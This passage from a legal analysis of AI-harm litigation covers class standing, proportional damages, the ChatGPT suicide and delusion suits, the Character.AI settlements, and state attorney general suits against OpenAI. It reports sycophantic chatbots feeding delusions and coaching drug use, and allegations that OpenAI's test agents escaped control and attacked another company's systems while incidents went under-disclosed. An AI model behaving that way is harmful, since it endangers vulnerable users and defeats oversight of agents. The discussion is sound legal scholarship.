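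The Court has since declined at least three more chances to settle the matter. It refused petitions from State Farm on June 16, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Jama*, 2025) and from Nissan that October (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Won't Decide Nissan's Question Regarding Class Members' Standing*, 2025). In March 2026 it refused another, in a case against the drug company Takeda. That petition also asked whether a class can use representative evidence to prove that each member relied on a misleading statement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Painters and Allied Trades District Council 82 Health Care Fund v. Takeda*). Appeals courts still differ over how many uninjured members are too many. In the rail freight case, uninjured members made up 12.7% of the class, which was enough to defeat certification.

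In Healy v. Milliman, the Ninth Circuit ruled that once a judge has certified a damages class, every member, named or unnamed, needs enough evidence of standing to survive summary judgment, the stage at which a judge disposes of claims that aren't worth a trial (Skadden, *The Class Action Chronicle*, 2026). The ruling matters for AI cases because the Ninth Circuit covers California, and so most of the large American AI companies. As is usual at summary judgment, the members need evidence that a jury could believe, not conclusive proof. For a hiring class, logs showing that an employer received each person's score, combined with a rerun, might be enough, but an average of 1 in 7 on its own probably wouldn't be.

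A class that asks only for a change in conduct has a much easier task. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. has reaffirmed that only one member of such a class needs standing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Class Action Litigation Newsletter Summer 2026* (2026).

### Paying everyone a share

Legal scholars have long looked for a way to make a company pay for harm when nobody can identify the victims. Rosenberg's *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984) proposed paying each person in proportion to the probability of causation:

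payment = probability of causation × loss.

If missing the interview stage cost each victim of the biased filter $7,000, all 7,000 rejected applicants would receive $1,000. The company would pay $7 million, which equals the harm it did. Under the ordinary rule, it would pay nothing if the relative risk were 1.9 but would pay everybody if it were 2.1, including the nearly half whom it didn't harm. Rosenberg thought mass exposure cases called for a system that gave companies the right incentives, and he wanted courts to decide them through class actions with standard schedules of damages.

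The drawback is that 6,000 people whom the AI did not harm receive money, while the 1,000 real victims get a seventh of what they lost. Rosenberg's method is also sensitive to small errors. If the fair filter would have rejected 6,600 people rather than 6,000, a 10% change, the number of victims falls from 1,000 to 400 and total damages fall by 60%. Epidemiologists often struggle to estimate a baseline that precisely. Experts with a preserved model have a better chance of doing so, once they agree on what a fair filter is.

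American courts have used versions of the idea when they had little choice. In 1995, Chicago set a cut-off score on a firefighters' exam that excluded a disproportionate number of Black applicants. About 6,000 of them had a claim, but the city would have hired only 132 more Black firefighters under a fair procedure. Under the 2011 remedy, 111 of them got jobs and the rest shared at least $30 million, or about $5,000 each. In Bishop v. Gainer (2001), a federal appeals court accepted awards that reflected each police officer's chance of winning a promotion. Several states let patients collect damages for the chance of recovery that a doctor's mistake took away.

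A new AI case probably could not end as the Chicago one did. *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* requires individual hearings on back pay, and *TransUnion* bars damages for people who were not injured. Lawyers might get around *TransUnion* by treating the lost chance itself as the injury, since every older applicant had to face the biased filter. Judge Lin used similar reasoning when she let the Workday age claims go forward together, but she was ruling only on whether people could join the case. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a rejected applicant to a doctoral program could not win damages over the university's use of race if it would have rejected him anyway.

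Porat and Stein's *Tort Liability Under Uncertainty* (2001) offers a narrower solution for cases in which the company is to blame for the uncertainty. They argue that someone who wrongfully destroys or fails to create the evidence a victim needs has done a separate kind of damage and should pay for it. A developer that deleted its logs or retired a model during a lawsuit could then owe compensation to users who can no longer prove their claims. American judges can already punish a company for destroying evidence that it had a duty to keep, and some European rules go further by presuming causation. The proposal would add more to existing law in cases where a company never kept evidence that it should have. It would not help the 7,000 applicants if the company kept everything but nobody can reconstruct the recruiters' decisions.

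### Training a model to answer for the jury

Salib (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, would use machine learning to answer the individual questions instead of averaging them. His procedure has four steps:

1. The court draws a representative sample of class members, and a jury decides their individual questions.
2. Experts train an algorithm on the evidence in those cases, with the jury's decisions as the correct answers.
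3. They test it on decided cases that they held back from the training.
4. The algorithm decides the remaining members' questions from each member's own evidence.

According to Salib, the Supreme Court's rejection of sampling in Dukes and its later decisions on statistical proof require accuracy about individuals, which his method tries to provide. He also offers a weaker version, in which either side may challenge the algorithm's answer about a particular person. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Kalajdzic finds the proposal persuasive. She notes that the parties could resolve a dispute over rival algorithms by testing both on the cases they had held back, and that few people would pay to challenge an answer when little money is at stake.

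This kind of accuracy can be misleading when few claims are valid. Suppose the algorithm correctly classifies 95% of victims and 95% of everyone else. Among the 7,000 rejected applicants, it would accept 950 of the 1,000 victims and 300 people who lost nothing, so 24% of the successful claimants would be uninjured. The table compares the rules, again assuming a loss of $7,000 per victim.

| Rule | People paid | Payment each | Company pays | Uninjured people paid | Victims left out |
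|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, on statistics alone | 0 | $0 | $0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rosenberg's proportional liability | 7,000 | $1,000 | $7 million | 6,000 | 0 |
| Individual answers, 95% accurate | 1,250 | $7,000 | $8.75 million | 300 | 50 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1,000 | $7,000 | $7 million | 0 | 0 |

Salib's method looks better than its rivals, and real juries presumably make mistakes too. He argues that his algorithms would be at least as accurate as the statistical methods the Supreme Court still allows. The method's weakness is that the algorithm learns to predict jury decisions, which are only as good as the evidence the jury saw. If the jury has only the 1 in 7 figure, it should reject every claim in the sample. The algorithm would then learn to reject every claim in the class, and would still score perfectly on its test.

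The method also needs many trials. A sample of 300 applicants would contain only about 43 valid claims for the algorithm to learn from, and 300 one-day hearings would take more than a year of court time. For a biased filter, rerunning the filter is simpler and more direct. Salib's proposal seems more useful for the stage after the filter, where an algorithm could learn from a jury's decisions, or perhaps from the recruiters' own past choices, which of the 1,000 would probably have got an interview.

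### Chatbots, delusion and suicide

Rerunning a chatbot can show that it would give the same dangerous answer, but not what the user would have done without that answer. Families who blame a chatbot for a death or a breakdown also face a dispute about general causation, which is whether a chatbot can cause that kind of harm at all. The hiring cases largely avoid this dispute.

OpenAI has published the largest figures. *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At 900 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.35 million people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so both estimates could change substantially.

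These numbers measure how many troubled people use ChatGPT. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so a product with hundreds of millions of users would have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on anyone. People may also turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. To show that the product caused harm, researchers need to compare the rate among its users with the rate among similar people who did not use it, or who used a safer version. OpenAI's figures include no such comparison, so nobody can calculate a relative risk from them.

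Clinical evidence covers fewer people in more detail. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her she was not crazy. The timing and the transcripts make it plausible that the chatbot contributed, but she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose notes suggested chatbot use had been harmful, often by feeding delusions. The true number could be higher, since doctors may not ask about chatbots, or lower, since some of these patients might have got worse anyway.

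Experiments show more clearly what the models do. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) tested eight language models with 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user becomes steadily more delusional. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never tried to steer the user toward safety. In OpenAI's own tests, clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Both results are good evidence that a model was defective and that the developer could have built a safer one. Neither test involved real users, so the results can't show how many people became ill or died.

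Fang and colleagues came closer to measuring an effect on people in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week randomized trial with 981 participants. Those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and it was far too small and short to measure suicide or psychosis.

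Some users may benefit from chatbots. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Self-reports from people who chose to keep using a product are weak evidence. But if chatbots prevent some deaths and cause others, the overall death rate could stay the same. The formula for the probability of causation would then give zero, which would be wrong for the families of people whose deaths the chatbots caused.

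The evidence makes it plausible that a sycophantic chatbot can worsen delusions or suicidal thinking in vulnerable people, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Even a small effect would matter at ChatGPT's scale. The world's suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year, so a population of 900 million would have about 81,000 suicides a year without any chatbot influence. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 2%, it would cause about 1,600 additional deaths a year. But the probability that it caused any particular user's suicide would be 0.02 ÷ 1.02, or about 2%, which is too low for any family to win a case on that figure.

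The same 1,600 deaths might be concentrated among a few users. Suppose that people who talk to the chatbot for hours every night about their despair account for 0.5% of the suicides that would have happened anyway, and that the chatbot multiplies their risk by five. The total increase is still 2%, but the probability of causation in this group is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Proving causation therefore depends largely on whether researchers can identify the users at greatest risk and measure their risk separately.

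The developers are best placed to do this. If OpenAI picks the users who try out its new versions at random, it already has an experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.07% to 0.084% in the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania each week, it would need about 616,000 users (less than 0.1% of its weekly users) on each version. No university could run such a study without the company's help. Signs in a conversation are not a diagnosis, and a more agreeable model may simply lead people to reveal more. But a clear difference between two randomly assigned versions would be much better evidence of general causation than anything now public, and every plaintiff who had used the worse version could rely on it.

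Specific causation would still depend on the individual. The law doesn't require the chatbot to be the only cause, and a company can generally be liable for harming someone who was already fragile. A long transcript may show a plan developing message by message, evidence that people suing over a drug never have. The transcript can also help the company. In the suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, OpenAI replied that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents point to other passages in the same conversations. A jury would have to weigh his history and those messages, and its findings would do very little to establish why another user died.

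## Coordinating injury suits that cannot become a class

Families who blame a chatbot for a death almost always sue separately, because each has to prove what caused its own loss. A court can still put their lawsuits before one judge. The families can then investigate the model together, and the results of a few early trials give a rough idea of what the other claims are worth.

### Why courts rarely certify injury classes

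The leading case is Amchem Products v. Windsor (1997). Twenty makers of asbestos products wanted to settle with everyone who had been exposed to their asbestos and had not yet sued, potentially hundreds of thousands of people or even millions. The Supreme Court held that these people did not belong in one class. They had been exposed to different products, in different ways and for different lengths of time. Some were dying of cancer and others had no symptoms, and many had smoked, which made it harder to tell what had made them ill. Their interests also conflicted, because people who were already ill wanted large payments at once, while healthy people wanted a fund that would still have money if they fell ill decades later.

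The Court accepted that injuries from a single cause, such as a disaster, might sometimes qualify for a class. Users of one chatbot fit that description better than the asbestos victims did, since one company built the product. But unlike passengers in a train crash, who all experience it at the same moment, ChatGPT's users talk to it for months about different things and have different medical histories. Injured people also have less need of a class action, because a lawyer who would never take a $40 claim may well take a death case that could be worth millions.

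### What separate suits can share

California lets a judge coordinate suits from different counties if they share a significant question. The judge can then have the company hand over its documents once for all the suits, rule on legal arguments that come up in every case, and choose a few suits for bellwether trials, which are early trials that show both sides how juries react.

Coordinated suits don't have to be as alike as the claims in a class action, because coordination only organizes the work. In McGhan Medical v. Superior Court (1992), a California appeals court favored coordinating about 600 breast implant suits, even though the implants came from several manufacturers, their designs differed, and the women had different injuries.

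Uniform behavior makes the shared work more useful, because the people who trained and tested a model can give evidence once for every plaintiff who used it. In a petition published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the lawyers in the ChatGPT litigation expected eight suits to need testimony from at least 20 people at OpenAI, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If 33 suits went ahead separately and each needed the same 20 people, the lawyers would have to question OpenAI's staff 660 times.

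If N people sue, C is the cost of proving how the company designed and tested the model, and c is the cost of proving what happened to one person, then

cost per suit = C ÷ N + c.

Suppose the shared evidence costs $5 million, and one person's medical records, transcripts and doctors cost $300,000. A family suing alone would spend $5.3 million. If 33 suits shared the evidence, each would cost about $452,000, and with 50 each would cost $400,000. The cost per suit can never fall below $300,000, so coordination helps people with grave injuries but not someone who lost $30.

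### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

Adam Raine's parents filed the first of these suits in August 2025. On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more in California's courts. These claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). On November 14, the lawyers asked to have all eight suits coordinated. Five concerned people aged 16 to 48 who had died, and three concerned people who had survived delusions or suicidal thoughts.

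According to the petition, the cases involved "the same product, the same version of that product, and the same defendants". This seems too strong, because OpenAI changed the model behind the name GPT-4o several times. Adam Raine died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so the update cannot explain his death. It may also have had little to do with the death of Zane Shamblin, 23, who died that July, almost three months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Their families need to show that other versions of GPT-4o had a similar fault. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 gave far fewer undesirable answers about suicide than GPT-4o may help them.

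Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026. His order covered twelve cases, the original eight and four newer ones, and left out a thirteenth because he saw no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice. OpenAI had filed a brief supporting coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT about his delusions. Jay Edelson represents both the Raines and the bank.

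OpenAI wanted the suits coordinated, but some of the plaintiffs did not. Coordination spares the company from defending the same decisions before several judges who might disagree. It also takes time. Judge Murphy paused all twelve suits until a permanent judge took over, which made OpenAI's own pending request for a pause unnecessary. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the next families and probably had the most to lose from waiting.

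The proceeding had about two dozen suits in July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, 2026: *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more that they expected to join it, in the same week that eight states sued the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026: *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, 2026: *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*).

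As the number of suits rises, the plaintiffs have less in common. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*). OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so Mathias's conversations in the weeks before he died must have been with a newer model. Evidence about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o would help his family only if the newer model inherited the fault or the company repeated the same careless decisions.

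The alleged harms differ too. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose say that GPT-4o acted as his "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Another couple blame ChatGPT for the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her epilepsy medication before she died (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who filed a related case in May, says he sent OpenAI four notifications about suicide and received no response. Sycophancy may explain why a model agreed with someone's delusions, but it explains a wrong dose less well and does not explain why a company would leave messages unanswered.

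### Suits outside the proceeding

A second suit over the deaths of Soelberg and his mother is in federal court. OpenAI asked that court to defer to the state proceeding, arguing that the two courts would duplicate work (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case*, 2026). Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, although he accepted that the cases shared important facts. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks OpenAI knew about, and Daily Journal reports that he thought its knowledge might differ between self-harm and harm to others. For example, OpenAI might have known that GPT-4o could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could make a user dangerous to other people.

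Suits over violence against other people also raise questions that have little to do with the model. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, families filed seven federal suits against OpenAI. According to Michigan Public (2026), they say that ChatGPT was defective and that the company was negligent because it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities. The decision not to report the shooter concerned one account, so proving it was wrong would do little for people suing over other incidents. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

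### OpenAI's defenses

Most of the coordinated suits include a claim for strict product liability, which lets someone injured by a defective product recover damages without proving that the company was careless. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and strict liability doesn't apply to services. Courts have disagreed about whether chatbots and social media platforms are products. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge treated a chatbot as a product because the complaint attacked particular design features. In 2023 a California judge considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined each feature of the social media platforms separately.

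A ruling that ChatGPT is not a product could remove strict liability from nearly all of the suits at once, because the question has the same answer for all 33 plaintiffs. The plaintiffs would still have their negligence claims, which require proof that OpenAI was careless. As of early December 2026, no ruling on this question and no trial date had been reported.

National Law Review raises another possible defense. Someone who challenges a product's design often has to describe a safer one, which may be difficult when even the developers can't trace an answer to a particular part of the model. But the families may not need to trace the answer. If a newer version of the model gives fewer dangerous answers to the same questions, a safer design was probably possible, though OpenAI could reply that it was not yet possible in early 2025.

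Defenses based on causation and misuse depend more on the individual user. In the Raine case, OpenAI says that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT led to his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). A manufacturer generally remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen, so every family could use evidence that OpenAI knew how easily people got past GPT-4o's safeguards. But statistics about ChatGPT's users are unlikely to settle whether Adam did so, or whether he would have died anyway.

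### The social media trials

The most similar litigation to have reached a verdict is over social media addiction. Young people and their families claim that Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat harmed them through features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback. They challenge the design rather than particular videos or posts because a federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from most claims over what their users publish. Families suing over chatbots make a similar argument about design, though Section 230 less clearly protects OpenAI because ChatGPT writes its own answers.

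In November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles rejected the social media companies' last attempt to avoid a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Must Stand Trial on Addiction Claims* (2025). Snap and TikTok settled with the first plaintiff, a young woman who had used the platforms since childhood. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70%. Judge Kuhl had thrown out the strict liability claims in 2023 because she did not consider the platforms products. The verdict therefore suggests that OpenAI could convince a court that its service is not a product and still lose at trial.

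For companies of this size, $6 million is trivial, but thousands of similar suits are pending. Crowell & Moring describes a parallel federal proceeding that alone includes thousands of claims from families, school districts, states and Native American tribes. If 2,000 people each had an even chance of winning $6 million, the companies could expect to pay $6 billion.

But one verdict is a poor basis for that calculation. In August the plaintiffs' lawyer asked to combine the second and third trials, and Meta's lawyer objected that they were "fundamentally different cases" (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*). Jury selection for the second trial began in October, with Meta and Snap as defendants (Law360's *Jury Selection Starts In 2nd Social Media Bellwether In LA*).

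Even several verdicts leave a lot of uncertainty about what the claims are worth. If plaintiffs won three of the first six bellwether trials in the ChatGPT litigation, and those six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a plaintiff's chance of winning would run from about 12% to 88%. If each successful claim were worth $6 million, the 33 claims together could be worth anything from $23 million to $175 million. Real bellwethers are even less informative, because each side usually argues for cases that suit it and a company can settle the ones it most fears before they reach a jury.

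The first verdict in the social media trials came roughly four years after those suits began. At that pace, the first ChatGPT verdict would come in 2029, more than three years after OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### How jurors divide the blame

Juries may also reach different results because they disagree about who is responsible for what an AI system does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each read short accounts of two of four accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the law can't hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

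Thirty-six percent of the participants blamed the AI in at least one of their two cases. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73%), participants shifted part of its share to the victim or the user instead of passing all of it on to the company. Some of them may have increased everyone's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for this, blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% of the answers.

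Three participants started with the same division of fault in the manuscript case: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows how they reassigned the AI's share, and what the company would owe on a $1 million loss if each party paid only for its own fault.

| Second answer | Victim | Company | User | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's whole share goes to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $550,000 |
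| Everyone's share rises in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $470,000 |
| The victim's and user's shares rise, and the company's falls | 25% | 30% | 45% | $300,000 |

In most of the GPT-4o suits, the user is also the victim, so any blame assigned to the user would reduce what the family receives. The misuse defense is therefore useful to OpenAI even when it doesn't defeat the claim entirely.

In a third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule with a sharp cut-off, such as one that gives nothing to a victim who is at least 50% at fault, and showed them what their answers would cost each side. Across the four rules tested, the cut-offs raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the line by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a statistically significant effect. The researchers conclude that jurors would seldom bend the facts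 to avoid such rules. They propose letting victims collect all the compensation they are owed from any company or user who was careless with generative AI. This would help when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

These percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The participants worked alone online from a paragraph of facts, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors, and none of the scenarios involved a suicide. But if people who start from the same view of an accident can leave the company owing either $300,000 or $550,000, two juries could easily value the same ChatGPT case very differently.

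### When one verdict binds the next case

A verdict generally can't bind plaintiffs who took no part in the trial, because they had no chance to argue their case, so the other 32 plaintiffs could continue even if OpenAI won the first ChatGPT trial. If OpenAI lost, a judge could sometimes stop it from contesting the same issue again, because it had already had that chance. The Supreme Court approved this for federal courts in Parklane Hosiery v. Shore (1979), and California's courts allow it too. The rule applies only if the first jury decided exactly the same issue, the parties actually contested it, and the verdict depended on it. California courts also generally wait until any appeal is over.

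Judges can refuse to apply the rule where it would be unfair, and they need this discretion. Suppose that OpenAI has a good defense and an 80% chance of winning each trial. Over 33 independent trials,

chance of at least one loss = 1 − 0.8^33 ≈ 99.9%.

If a single loss settled the issue in every remaining case, the company would almost certainly lose most of them eventually, despite having the better argument. A judge would therefore be reluctant to let one loss bind the company in the remaining cases when other juries had sided with it.

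The rule can be powerful when the verdicts agree, as it was against the chemical company DuPont. Its West Virginia plant had released the chemical C8 into local drinking water, and about 3,500 people sued. DuPont lost three trials in a row and then settled. When more people sued, the judge barred the company from disputing that it had been negligent toward them, so the jury had to decide little more than whether C8 had caused each person's illness and how much to award in damages. The next jury awarded one cancer patient $40 million. A federal appeals court upheld the approach in 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023, although Justice Clarence Thomas objected that a few selected trials should not decide so much. The DuPont cases were unusually alike, because the company had agreed in an earlier settlement not to dispute that C8 could cause certain diseases.

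The ChatGPT plaintiffs could hope for something similar on a narrow question, such as whether GPT-4o was unreasonably dangerous in June 2025 or what OpenAI knew about the danger by then. Such a finding would be much harder to apply to the model that Mathias Habib was using in 2026. If the jury finds only that OpenAI was negligent on its verdict form, nobody can tell whether it objected to the model's design, the testing or the lack of a warning, so a judge can't treat any one of these as settled. The plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for a separate answer on each, while OpenAI has a reason to prefer a single answer.

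### The Character.AI settlements

A company can avoid a binding finding by settling before the verdict. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become obsessed with one of its chatbots. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, holding that the companies had not yet shown that the First Amendment barred it (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). Her ruling also treated a chatbot as a product.

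By November 2025 Garcia's lawyers had six suits pending against Character.AI in federal courts. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York, on undisclosed terms. The agreement came about 15 months after the first complaint, far less time than the social media plaintiffs needed to get a verdict. The families agreed to settle without a class or a formal coordinated proceeding. It probably helped that the same lawyers handled many of the suits and could reuse what they had learned.

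Because the terms are secret, other families can't use them to judge what their own claims are worth. No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused a death, so later plaintiffs would have to prove both from the beginning. They can cite Judge Conway's ruling, but other judges don't have to follow it.

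## Suits by attorneys general and European consumer groups

State governments can also sue AI companies, and they avoid most of the obstacles that private plaintiffs face. An attorney general, the chief lawyer of a US state, doesn't need a judge to certify a class, doesn't have to find everyone the company harmed, and hasn't signed an arbitration clause. European consumer organizations have some of the same advantages.

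### Why a state needs no class

When an attorney general enforces a consumer protection law, the claim belongs to the state. The state doesn't have to show that millions of residents have similar claims, because the residents aren't the ones suing.

Residents' arbitration agreements don't prevent an attorney general from suing either. Eric Baker, a cook at a Waffle House in South Carolina, lost his job in 1994 after having a seizure at work. He had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with the restaurant, but he complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which sued in its own name. In EEOC v. Waffle House (2002), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Baker's agreement did not bind the agency, even when it sought back pay and damages for him. The dissenters objected that the agency could now win in court what Baker had promised to seek only in arbitration. State courts have applied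 the majority's reasoning to state governments. In 2023, a California appeals court refused to send the state's cases against Uber and Lyft to arbitration, although the state wanted restitution for drivers who had signed arbitration agreements.

Attorneys general can often demand evidence before they sue, whereas private plaintiffs usually have to file a complaint first and get it as far as discovery. A coalition of attorneys general was requesting information from OpenAI in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). California subpoenaed the company on September 30 and sued less than seven weeks later.

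Uniform behavior is even more useful to a state than to a class. If tests show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one in 25 people who ask a certain question, a class still has to work out who got the advice and what happened to them. A state that claims only that the product was unfair, or that the company lied about its safety, may be able to rely on the test results without showing who was harmed or how.

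### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. It accuses them of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence, invent facts and make teenagers dependent on it.

Four of the ten counts rely on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. A statement breaks that law if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave that person worse off. The state can use OpenAI's advertisements and ChatGPT's behavior to argue this, without proving that a particular person believed the advertisements. One of the four counts, which also depends mainly on the company's conduct, alleges that OpenAI collected data from children under 13 without their parents' verified consent.

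Florida has more to prove on its other counts. It also sues for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud, alleging that OpenAI's conduct caused injuries and that consumers relied on the company's claims. These counts could involve the state in the same arguments about causation as the families who are suing privately. The last count is public nuisance, an old claim over harm to the community as a whole, and courts disagree about how far it extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law unsuited to the sale of products. A California appeals court had taken a broader view in 2017, holding paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes.

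On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not. Each state then adds what its own laws allow. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the consumer protection claims:

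- false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight;
- hiding the use of flattery and a humanlike manner to keep people talking;
- selling a product without adequate testing or age checks;
- offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
- failing to secure the environments in which OpenAI tested its agents, and concealing the incidents that followed.

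Arkansas adds claims of negligence, defective design and violations of a state law on minors' privacy. Montana says that OpenAI collected precise location data without consent, and Iowa asks for higher penalties where older residents were harmed.

California sued OpenAI on November 16 under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state mainly alleges that OpenAI tested powerful agents without adequate safeguards, and that in July some of them attacked another company's systems. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is true, the discrepancy supports a deception claim whether or not any Californian was hurt.

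The table compares five of the ten suits. *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI and demand changes to ChatGPT* (Walker, 2026) gives the figures for Iowa, Nebraska and Idaho.

| State | Penalty sought for each violation | Some of the orders sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Up to $10,000 if willful | Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks; get parents' consent before collecting young children's data |
| Iowa | Up to $40,000 | Delete residents' data; suspend new tests of advanced models until outsiders verify the safeguards |
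| Nebraska | $50,000 under a law on online services for minors | Change how ChatGPT operates |
| Idaho | $5,000 | Keep advanced models in secure environments, with independent checks |
| California | $2,500 from each of two defendants | End the alleged unlawful practices; surrender the profits from them |

Some of these orders would affect far more people than live in the state. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that on September 28 Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Building a separate model for Florida would be harder for OpenAI than showing Floridians different advertisements, so a state judge may hesitate to control how a California company trains a model for the whole world.

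OpenAI says it has parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company told California the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The timing of the alleged conduct may help the company more. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that all the allegations in the October suits may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI could still face penalties for past conduct, but a state that wants a court to order a redesign needs evidence about the current version. The states say it is far from clear that this version is safer.

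### Counting the violations

The penalties depend on what counts as one violation. If v is the number of violations, d the number of defendants and f the maximum fine, then

maximum penalty = v × d × f.

Suppose that OpenAI made three misleading statements and a million Californians read them. If a judge counted each statement as one violation, California could collect at most 3 × 2 × $2,500 = $15,000. If the judge instead counted one violation per reader, the maximum would be $5 billion.

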